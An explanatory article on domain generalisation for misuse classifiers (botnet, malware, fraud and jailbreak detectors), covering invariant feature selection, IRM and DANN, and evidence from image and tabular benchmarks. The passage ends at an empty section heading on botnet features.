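# Does selecting features that hold across datasets help misuse classifiers catch new attacks?

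## What an invariant feature is and what transfer to new attacks means

A misuse classifier is a model that labels an input, such as network traffic, a program, a bank transaction or a prompt to a language model, as malicious or benign. Network operators use these classifiers to detect botnets (groups of hijacked machines under one attacker's control), antivirus companies to detect malware, banks to detect fraud, and AI developers to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules). A classifier is trained on examples that have already been labelled, so it learns about past attacks. Its error rate often rises in use, because the networks and customers are different and attackers have since changed their methods.

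Domain generalisation, a branch of machine learning, offers a remedy. The developer trains on several datasets instead of one and keeps only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. A feature is a measured property of the input, such as the port a connection uses or the permissions an app requests. Features that pass this check are called invariant. The reasoning is that a pattern found on five networks probably has something to do with the attacks, because an accident of one network is unlikely to recur on the other four. This doesn't establish that the pattern also holds for attacks nobody has recorded yet, which is a harder question.

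### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most misuse classifiers give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold flags fewer benign inputs but misses more attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) built a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to detect malicious prompts. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71.2% to 59.5% and the share of benign prompts it flagged from 6.8% to 3.7%.

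A classifier's false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs the classifier doesn't flag, so random flagging scores 50%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

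Attacks are usually rare, so a low error rate can be misleading. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On data with a hundred benign inputs for each attack, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 real detections. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 500,000 online bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. A model that approved every application would be about 99% accurate, so the paper instead measured how much fraud a model catches at a 5% false positive rate, the limit banks usually set to avoid driving customers away. At that rate, even if a model caught all the fraud, about five in every six applications it flagged would be legitimate.

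F1 also depends on how many attacks the test data contain. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained an Android malware detector on data that were 90% malware and tested it on apps from later years. Its F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were. The score was higher because the test had fewer benign apps that the detector could mistake for malware, not because the detector had become better at finding malware. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of attacks.

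### Four kinds of distribution shift

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one dataset, one network or one year. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines covariate shift as a change in the features alone, prior probability shift as a change in the class proportions alone, and concept shift as a change in the relation between features and class. Security researchers tend to call all of these concept drift. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) does the same because in practice it is very hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each. For questions about new attacks, sorting shifts by what has happened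 in the world is more useful.

The environment can change while the attacks stay the same, as when a company installs a detector trained on another company's traffic. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a medical equivalent, in which a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. For network traffic, *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports random forests (classifiers that let many decision trees vote) with 95.08% and 99.79% accuracy on the two datasets they were trained on. Each scored below 40% on the other dataset. The change of environment probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because two public datasets rarely contain exactly the same attacks.

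The proportions of known attacks can also change, so that a type that was rare in training becomes common. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, and they judge a model under it by its performance on the worst group instead of its average performance. One of their models, which classifies land use in satellite images, was 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Its average accuracy would fall if more of the images came from Africa, even if its accuracy on each continent stayed the same. Similarly, a malware detector that does well on common families and badly on rare ones would become less accurate on average if the rare families became more common.

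A malware family is a group of closely related programs. *FARM* (2026), a study of malware classification, distinguishes the arrival of wholly new families from the changes that malware authors make within a known family to evade detection. A variant of a known family is likely to keep some of the old traces, but a new family may share none of them. Barbero and colleagues describe an especially bad case, in which the new family is indistinguishable from benign software in the features that the detector measures. Selecting or reweighting those features cannot help in that case, because they all lack the information needed to tell the two apart.

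Attackers also respond to the detector. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) models this as a game in which one side commits to a prediction rule and the other sees the rule, then changes some of the features. In its example, an insurer sets premiums by a car's colour and its number of safety features. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of an accident claim, while changing the colour lowers only the premium. An attacker looks for features like the colour, which they can change to get past a classifier while staying malicious. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys cases where a deployed model changes the data it later receives, and it includes adversarial examples because the attacker computes each altered input from the model's behaviour. According to *Performative Prediction* (2020), the common response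 is to retrain repeatedly on the data the population produces after adapting.

Pombal and colleagues simulated such a response in their bank data. They added two synthetic features that made fraud easier to spot in one group of applicants, trained 50 models, and then let the fraudsters in that group adapt until the two features carried no information. The models that had looked best before the change no longer did afterward. They had relied mostly on the two easy features and had failed to learn some useful patterns already in the data. So a feature that attackers can change does harm even before they change it, because the model learns less from other features. In the simulation, fraudsters adapted completely and immediately, but real fraudsters may be slower or less thorough.

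### Why a random split cannot measure transfer

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled data, train on most of it and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this so that every example serves once as test data. The shuffle spreads every source over both parts, so none of the four shifts occurs between them. Kan and colleagues note that in malware research a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training set, whereas new families are unknown after deployment. In their data, which cover 2014 to 2018, the Android detector Drebin reached an F1 of 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation, but only 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the later years. Cross-validation also used training apps from all five years instead of one, so part of the difference may come from having more training data.

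A classifier can also score well on a random split by using dataset shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only because of how someone collected the data. Arp and colleagues show that most benign Android apps in public collections come from Google Play, while apps that many virus scanners flag come largely from Chinese app stores. They trained the malware classifier Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese stores. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign, so Drebin had partly learned to recognise the app store. When the malware came from Google Play instead, Drebin's recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. Its accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because benign apps outnumbered malware ten to one.

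The same mistake can happen with collections of prompts. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's test, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a model can label the prompts in these eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset. The datasets are easy to recognise, as a classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time.

In the held-out-dataset test, or leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), the tester trains the classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Learning the quirks of the training datasets then doesn't improve the score unless the left-out dataset shares them. Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets.

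The test measures different things depending on what the tester leaves out. Leaving out a network tests whether the classifier works in a new environment, while leaving out a whole category of attack tests whether it catches a new category. If the omitted dataset contains the same attacks as the others, a good score is no evidence about new attacks. Fomin adds that the test is too easy when the datasets were built the same way, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the procedure with 29 prompt datasets and finds that accuracy varies between held-out datasets with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 to 0.30, against 0.01 between random folds. The choice of held-out dataset mattered more than the design of the probe, so a single average over held-out datasets is a poor guide to performance on the next one.

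### Three ways to pursue invariance

Every domain generalisation method has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, because the developer has no data from the new domain (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). Methods differ in what they assume stays the same and how they look for it. The baseline for all of them is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from every training domain and minimises the average error.

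One approach is feature selection: keep some of the measured features and discard the rest. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, define a set of features S as invariant if the distribution of the label Y, given the values of those features, is the same in every pair of domains j and k:

P_j(Y | X_S) = P_k(Y | X_S)

A set of features is invariant if, once their values for an input are known, learning which domain the input came from would not change the odds that it is malicious. Invariance is a property of the whole set, so features can be invariant together even if none is invariant alone. Feature selection is appealing because it produces a list that an analyst can read and compare with what is known about the attacks.

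The usual justification for selecting invariant features is causal. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that features with a causal link to the target tend to keep their relation to it across domains. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, however, expect the relation to hold when the features cause the label and usually to change when they are its effects. Most features of an attack are effects, such as the odd connections an infected machine makes, so the justification applies less well to misuse detection.

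Selection also needs features that are individually meaningful, and the words of a prompt or the bytes of a program often are not. The alternative is a learned representation, a set of new features that a model computes from the raw input. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) is an early example of this approach. In domain-adversarial training (DANN), a later and popular version, a second network is trained to predict the domain from the representation. Training penalises the main network when that prediction is correct, which should make the representation similar across domains.

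A penalty can also act on the decision rule. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the domains look different but seeks a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. Penalties and learned representations overlap as categories, since DANN and IRM both use a penalty to shape a representation. These methods produce no list of kept features to inspect, so only tests can show what the model has discarded.

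Domain adaptation, a neighbouring field, allows the developer some data from the domain where the classifier will be used. The data may be unlabelled or include a few labels, which *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) calls the supervised case. Until defenders have captured a sample of a new attack, they can only generalise from other data. Once they have some samples, they can adapt, and relying only on invariant features may then reduce accuracy, because a feature that is useless elsewhere can be the best clue to the attack at hand.

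### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two datasets contain botnet attacks and normal traffic from two networks, and each flow (the traffic of one connection) either has or lacks three features. A flow has feature A if the sending machine has many failed connections, and feature B if it goes to one particular port. Feature C is an artefact of the recording, such as a timestamp format that the attack files happen to share. In each dataset, the selection rule measures the gap between the percentage of attack flows and the percentage of normal flows that have a feature. It keeps the feature if this gap differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two datasets.

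| Feature | Dataset 1, attack / benign | Dataset 2, attack / benign | Gap in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many failed connections | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% | 70, then 70 | kept |
| B: traffic to one port | 95% / 2% | 90% / 5% | 93, then 85 | kept |
| C: recording artefact | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 98, then 0 | rejected |

The rule correctly rejects C, which does no better than chance on the second dataset. A developer with only the first dataset would have chosen C over the others, since it alone gives a balanced accuracy of 99% there, and testing on a random split of that dataset would have confirmed the figure.

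Suppose a new botnet appears that uses other ports. B occurs in 5% of its flows and in 5% of benign flows, so a detector based on B catches 5% of the attack, passes 95% of benign traffic and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The new bots fail to connect as often as the old ones did, so A stays at 85%. The selection removed the artefact, but the two datasets contained no evidence that B was specific to the old attacks. Testing on a held-out dataset would not have exposed the problem either, because B alone scores 96.5% on the first dataset and 92.5% on the second, better than A on both.

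A detector that uses both A and B can still fail on the new botnet. Suppose that the two features are independent within each class, that attacks and benign flows count equally, and that the classifier weighs each feature by its average rates in the two datasets. Having B then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 26, and lacking it divides them by about 13. Having A multiplies them by only 8. B therefore determines the result whenever the two features disagree, so the combined classifier gives the same answers as B alone, including on the new botnet. Lowering the threshold so that either feature is enough to raise an alarm would catch 81% of the new attack and flag 14.5% of benign flows, but the old data give no reason to accept so many false alarms.

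The rule in the example is also simpler than the formal definition, which concerns the probability of an attack given the feature. That probability depends on how common attacks are. If half of all flows are attacks, 89% of flows with feature A are attacks, but if only 1% of all flows are attacks, that share falls to 7.5%. Feature A separates the classes equally well in both cases, but the operator has to choose a new threshold.

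Each invented feature has real counterparts. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds that features describing the state of a connection carry over between datasets of botnet traffic better than packet-level details do, which supports using features like A. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), a study of industrial networks, treats ports as a possible shortcut and cites earlier work that removed ports and IP addresses to try to make a detector transfer better. For C, Arp and colleagues mention intrusion data in which most attacks come from one part of a network, so a model may learn a range of IP addresses instead of the attack.

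In Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' formal account, the method needs features that are invariant across the training domains and stay invariant in the new one. Developers can check only the first condition on their training data, so a reason to trust A over B has to come from knowledge of how botnets work. An operator can easily change a port, but a bot that looks for victims by trying random addresses will keep running into machines that do not answer. Features that an attacker cannot remove without breaking the attack are called conserved features. A looks like one, but it is conserved only as long as the bots search at random. An operator who gives them a list of known vulnerable machines removes most of the failed connections.

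## When invariance guarantees transfer, and how it fares on images and tables

To use the invariance condition, P_j(Y | X_S) = P_k(Y | X_S), a developer needs a way to find feature sets S that meet it and a reason to expect it to hold in a domain they have no data from. Of the best-known methods, invariant causal prediction applies the condition to subsets of the measured features, IRM applies it to the classifier, and DANN puts a different condition on the representation alone.

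### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, test every subset of the features:

1. Choose a subset S and fit one model that predicts Y from X_S on the pooled data.
2. Compare the model's errors in the different domains. For a linear model, this means testing whether the errors have the same mean and variance everywhere. Reject S if they don't.
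3. Repeat for all subsets, including the empty one, and keep only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95%, every feature kept is a direct cause of the label. The set of all direct causes is invariant, provided that the developer has measured all of them and that the link from causes to label is the same in every domain. This set therefore passes the test with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, every feature kept must belong to it, because the method keeps only features that appear in every passing subset.

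The search takes a lot of computation, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The method is also conservative. If the domains hardly differ, nearly every subset passes, including the empty one, and the method selects no features.

The method has a more basic problem for a botnet detector, because it is designed to find causes of the label and most features of an attack are effects. In the invented example above, feature A, many failed connections, is equally common within each class in both datasets. If attacks make up the same share of both datasets, the probability of an attack is equal even without any features, so the empty set passes and the method again keeps nothing. If the shares differ, the probability of an attack given A differs too, so A fails. Either way, the method discards the one feature the developer wants. The selection rule in that example kept A because it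 came closer to comparing P(X_S | Y) than P(Y | X_S). That class-conditional version of invariance has its own weakness, which a counterexample below shows.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, learns a representation φ and a classifier w on top of it. Writing R_e(w∘φ) for the average error in domain e, the aim is to

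minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w must also be the best possible classifier on φ in each domain e separately.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain for each candidate representation. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by the number w = 1 and penalises any domain in which a different number would do better:

minimise over φ: Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

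The derivative measures how much the error in domain e would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every domain, none would benefit from its own scaling. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test the method. The task is to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. A classifier that relies only on colour is therefore 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

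Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the error is the squared difference, and a predictor outputs +c for one colour and −c for the other. The error is lowest at c = 0.8 in the first training domain and at c = 0.6 in the second. The best compromise is c = 0.7, where the average error is 0.51 and the derivatives are −0.14 and +0.14. A predictor that uses shape has its lowest error at c = 0.5 in both domains, so both derivatives are zero there, but its error is 0.75. Ordinary training therefore selects colour, which has the lower error. With λ = 20, the penalty raises the average total for colour to 0.90 per domain, while the total for shape stays at 0.75, so training selects shape.

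The practical penalty is weaker than the original condition, which requires that no other classifier do better. A zero derivative shows only that rescaling the output wouldn't help. The choice of λ also matters, since in this example colour would still score better with λ set to 5.

### Domain-adversarial training

Training in DANN, which Ganin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, looks for

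min over φ and w, max over d: L_label(w∘φ) − λ · L_domain(d∘φ)

where d is the domain classifier and each L is an average error. In each training step, d adjusts to recognise the domain better. The gradient of its error then passes back to the representation with its sign reversed, so φ changes in the direction that makes the domain harder to recognise. Meanwhile φ and w adjust to predict the label. If training succeeds, the distribution of φ(X) is the same in every domain.

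The labels play no part in that last condition, and this causes trouble when some datasets contain more attacks than others. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, set out the inequality behind the problem, where D is a distance between distributions:

D(labels in j, labels in k) ≤ D(φ(X) in j, φ(X) in k) + error in j + error in k

Suppose 10% of one dataset and 50% of another are attacks. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier built on it flags the same share of each. Its two error rates must then total at least 40 percentage points, an average of at least 20%, however good the original features were. Security datasets often differ this much in their share of attacks. A variant called C-DANN aligns the representation separately within each class, which avoids this source of error.

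### What a guarantee requires

An invariant classifier is guaranteed to work in a new domain only if three conditions hold. First, an invariant set of features must exist and carry enough information to classify accurately. Second, every misleading feature must behave differently in at least some of the training domains, because comparing the domains can't expose a feature that behaves the same in all of them. Third, the relation that held in training must also hold in the new domain. Feature B in the invented example, traffic to one port, failed the second and third conditions.

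Vuong and colleagues give formal conditions for transfer. They assume that the training domains together cover every value that the causes of the label can take. Under that assumption, a classifier that is optimal in every training domain is optimal in all domains if any one of three conditions holds: its representation is invariant, the training domains cover every combination of causal and misleading factors, or the developer augments the data with every transformation that leaves the causal factors unchanged. The second condition is hard to meet, since five causal and ten misleading yes-or-no factors already have 32,768 combinations. The assumption about causes is a particular problem for new attacks, because a new type of attack may do something that no recorded attack did.

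Developers cannot confirm these conditions from training data. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, prove that different underlying causal features can produce exactly the same data, even when the data include deliberate changes of domain. This is compatible with the guarantee of Peters and colleagues, who assume that the causes are among the measured features, whereas Mahajan and colleagues treat the case where a model has to construct the causal features from raw inputs such as pixels.

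### A representation that passes the test and fails

Mahajan and colleagues also show that a representation can satisfy class-conditional invariance in training and still fail. In their example, the label Y is 1 if a stable quantity x_c is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The classifier's only inputs are x₁, which is x_c plus an offset that depends on the domain, and x₂, which is the offset itself. In network data, x₁ could be a machine's count of failed connections, x₂ the usual count on its network, and x_c the difference between them.

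All the quantities in the table are spread evenly over the ranges shown.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x_c when Y = 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x_c when Y = 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁ when Y = 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ when Y = 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

The offset is one higher in the second training domain, but x_c happens to be one lower in both classes. The two changes cancel, so within each class x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains. A classifier that predicts Y = 1 when x₁ is at least 1.5 is 100% accurate on both. In the new domain, it correctly classifies every input with Y = 0 but only a quarter of those with Y = 1, so its accuracy is 62.5% if the classes are equally common.

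The right representation is x₁ − x₂, which equals x_c and gives 100% accuracy in all three domains. The class-conditional test rejects it because the distribution of x_c within each class differs between the training domains, and selects the wrong representation instead.

The other two versions of invariance also fail to exclude x₁. In both training domains, all inputs with x₁ between 2 and 4 have Y = 1, and those between −1 and 1 have Y = 0. So P(Y | x₁) is the same in both, and one classifier is optimal in both, as IRM requires. If the two classes are equally common, x₁ also has the same overall distribution in the two domains, which is what DANN optimizes for. A third training domain in which the changes did not cancel would have exposed the problem.

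Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance leads to a classifier that generalises if the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Attack data are unlikely to meet that condition, since one network's bots may scan much faster than another's.

Even when the condition holds, a model may learn the wrong feature. In a second test, Mahajan and colleagues used a dataset with one feature that has a simple, linear relation to the label and another that has a more complicated but stable relation. The simple feature had no noise in one training domain, noise in 10% of examples in the other, and noise in every example in the new domain. Ordinary training reached 100% and 96% accuracy on the training domains but 57.6% on the new one, where DANN reached 53.0% and C-DANN 55.9%. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that networks learn the simple feature first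 and then keep it because it satisfies the invariance penalty well enough. A method given information about which examples shared the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8%, but a developer with that information would already know most of what the method is supposed to learn.

### How many domains are enough

Since a misleading feature survives when the training domains fail to vary it, more domains should help. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, calculate how many are needed under two assumptions. The domains, old and new, must be random draws from one fixed distribution over domains, and some available classifier must have an error comfortably below a limit τ on all of them. The learner then picks the classifier whose error on its worst training domain is lowest. After n training domains, with probability 1 − δ, the share of new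 domains on which its error exceeds τ is at most of the order of

(d · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest collection of domains for which, however it is split in two, some available classifier has low error on one part and high error on the other. If all domains are similar in the right sense, d is 1. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this rate by much more than logarithmic factors.

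Ignoring constants and logarithms, a family of classifiers with d = 10 would need about 200 training domains to fail on no more than 5% of new ones. Fomin's collection of prompts has 17 datasets, which is large for this field. The bound also assumes that new domains are drawn at random, but an attacker who can choose the next domain will look for one where the classifier fails.

Dwork and colleagues' learner uses no invariance penalty. It differs from ordinary training only in minimizing error on the worst domain instead of the average error. In their example, one classifier has an error of 30% on every domain, and another has 0% on half of them and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, although it is no better than guessing on half the domains.

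Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) find in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, even in a simple linear model, IRM is guaranteed to discard misleading features only if the training domains outnumber them. An intrusion dataset with 80 features and a handful of recorded networks is unlikely to meet this condition.

### What invariance throws away

Strict invariance discards features that are useful in only some domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with four domains. One feature equals the label in the first two domains and is noise in the other two, and a second feature does the reverse. A representation that must behave identically in all four has to drop information that predicts the label perfectly in half of them. Attack families could easily follow this pattern,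 for example if one botnet is detectable by its ports and another by its timing.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version for class-conditional invariance. If the best representation satisfies the condition exactly, adding domains cannot increase the information it carries about the label, and may reduce it. In *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a lower limit on the information lost when a representation's joint distribution with the label is the same in every domain. Such a representation can carry no more information about the label than the inputs do in the least informative domain. If the inputs carry 0.9 bits of information about the label in two domains and 0.5 bits in a third, the representation loses at least 0.4 bits in each of the first two.

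A second theorem by Long and colleagues extends this to the new domain, where the lowest error achievable with the invariant representation exceeds the lowest achievable with a richer one by at least the label information that invariance discarded. But the theorem compares the best classifiers for the new domain, and finding those would take labelled data from it. A classifier trained on old domains may use the extra information wrongly, as the colour classifier in Colored MNIST does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a developer would do better without invariance.

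Experiments suggest that a strong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. Vuong and colleagues tested a penalty that compresses the representation, on the theory that compression removes misleading information. They used PACS, which contains images of the same kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100, average accuracy on the style left out of training fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

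Nguyen and colleagues separated the benefit of adding training domains from the harm of aligning them. On a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits, they increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while holding the total number of images fixed. With a weak version of CORAL, a method that aligns the averages and correlations of features across domains, accuracy rose from about 51% with 3 domains to 72.0% with 9, then slipped to 69.4% with 17. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy peaked at 67.7% and ended at 59.8%. Adding domains helped at first in both cases, so the variety itself was useful. The later decline was larger under the stronger penalty, which suggests that forced alignment was its main cause.

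### Tests on images

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had introduced IRM a year earlier, compared it with seven other specialised methods and ordinary training. They trained 45,900 networks on the seven image datasets in their test suite, DomainBed, and tested each network on a held-out domain. With settings chosen on held-back data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, DANN 66.4%, and CORAL, the best method, 67.2%. They tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of them.

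Part of the explanation is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ordinary training the same large networks, image augmentation and careful tuning as the other methods. Their version of ordinary training beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with a weaker baseline.

IRM's one clear success is on Colored MNIST, where the training domains contain a misleading feature that reverses. When settings were chosen by checking accuracy on the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training, close to the 75% that shape alone allows. When settings were chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could find the right feature, but the developer could not tell from the training data which settings would make it do so, and someone building a detector for unknown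 attacks has the same problem.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng et al., 2025) gives another reason why ordinary training is hard to beat on these benchmarks. A picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph or a cartoon, so a single classifier can be right in every domain, and pooling the data is enough to learn it. In other problems, the right answer for the same input can depend on the domain. Two hundred connections an hour may be normal for a mail server but a sign of infection in a thermostat. Zhu and colleagues prove that in such cases a classifier with no information about the domain is worse than one that has some, such as a description of the network or a sample of its unlabelled traffic. For instance, suppose that in a two-class problem the best classifiers with and without that information disagree on 10% of inputs, and the informed one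 is right on at least 90% of those. The information then reduces the error rate by between 8 and 10 percentage points. Invariance instead removes information that identifies the domain.

Later methods have improved on ordinary training, but mostly without enforcing invariance. In Vuong and colleagues' comparison on five image datasets, ordinary training averaged 63.3%, IRM 61.6% and DANN 62.6%. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and has no invariance penalty, reached 66.9%. Adding IRM to SWAD lowered this to 65.4%, and adding DANN left it almost unchanged at 66.8%. Vuong and colleagues' own method aligns domains only among inputs for which the classifier makes similar predictions. Combined with SWAD, it reached 67.9%, one point higher than SWAD alone.

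The results of Nguyen and colleagues' June 2026 comparison follow the same pattern on PACS. The scores are averages over the four styles, each left out in turn, and can be compared only between methods that start from the same pretrained network.

| Method | Pretrained network | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 83.8% |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1% |
| DANN | ResNet-50 | 79.4% |
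| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4% |
| Ordinary training | DeiT-S | 86.2% |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3% |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9% |

Most of IRM's shortfall against ordinary training comes from sketches, where it scores 71.1% against 77.1%. On photographs the two are level. Fishr is also a kind of invariance method, since it makes the training gradients vary by the same amount in each domain, so invariance doesn't always hurt performance. SAGM looks for solutions that remain good when the network's weights change slightly. GMoE divides the work among several small networks called experts.

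MESSI, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, also uses experts, but each expert aligns only the domains and classes it mostly handles. The same architecture had an accuracy of 89.1% with no alignment and 87.1% when every domain was aligned with every other. Selective alignment alone gave 89.0%, no better than none. MESSI reached 90.9% only with added penalties that made the model assign each input decisively and spread inputs evenly across experts. The best result in the table therefore comes from a method that does not try to learn one representation that is invariant across all domains.

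### Tests on tables

Images are an awkward test of feature selection because nobody can say which pixels cause a label. That question is easier to ask about tables of named measurements, which intrusion detectors and fraud models mostly use. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), used 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains.

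Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort each task's features by hand. Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome and are hardly influenced by it. A wider "arguably causal" group also includes features whose influence is plausible or runs both ways. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. In the diabetes prediction task, for example, education and former smoking are causal, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. Of that task's 25 features, 4 were causal, 17 were causal or arguably causal, and 6 were anti-causal. They then trained a range of models on each group of features, chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and tested it on the new domain.

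In all 16 tasks, models using all features were more accurate than those using only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models using the wider causal group came in between. Models using all features also lost no more accuracy in the new domain than the causal-only models did. This is harder to explain away than the difference in accuracy, because causal features are supposed to provide stability. In the tasks with clearly anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. This matters for misuse detection because most of the evidence there consists of effects of misuse.

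The specialised methods did not make the idea work either. IRM and related methods performed about as well as standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features, though only eight of the tasks had enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction and other algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or selected features that did no better than the hand-picked ones.

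Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features from expert knowledge, so their main comparison tests the causal justification for invariance more than the practice of keeping features that recur across datasets. A feature can recur without being causal. They may also have sorted some features wrongly, although the results held when they moved single features between groups. The greater limit for security is that the people in these datasets, such as patients being diagnosed, weren't trying to defeat the classifier.

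### The case for the worst shift

Causal features were never supposed to give the best accuracy under every change. The theoretical claim that Nastl and Hardt examine is about the worst case:

θ_causal = the θ that minimises the maximum, over all distributions Q, of E_Q[ loss(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

Here Q ranges over every distribution that can result from setting the features to arbitrary values without changing the mechanism that produces Y. The causal predictor's error stays within a known limit however far the features shift, and no other predictor has a lower limit. When the features shift only a little, a predictor that also uses non-causal features can have much lower error.

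In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that uses colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label. If that agreement falls from an average of 85% in training to 80% in a new domain, the colour classifier is still five points more accurate. It falls behind once agreement drops below 75%, and at 10% it is 65 points less accurate. A benchmark with only mild shifts will therefore favour colour, however often researchers repeat it. Nastl and Hardt found the same in their simulations, where causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong.

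They conclude that their results suggest the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, but don't refute the theory itself. They also conclude that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. Security is a reasonable place to look for such datasets, because an attacker who learns that a detector relies on one port has good reason to stop using that port entirely. Hospital and census records lack changes this large and targeted.

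The guarantee doesn't fully carry over. It requires the mechanism that produces the label to stay the same while the features change. An attacker who changes an effect of the label, such as the port a bot uses, also changes that feature's relation to the label. Effects are therefore not safe against the worst shift unless they are conserved, even if their relation to the label was identical in every training dataset.

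## Botnet features chosen because they recur across datasets

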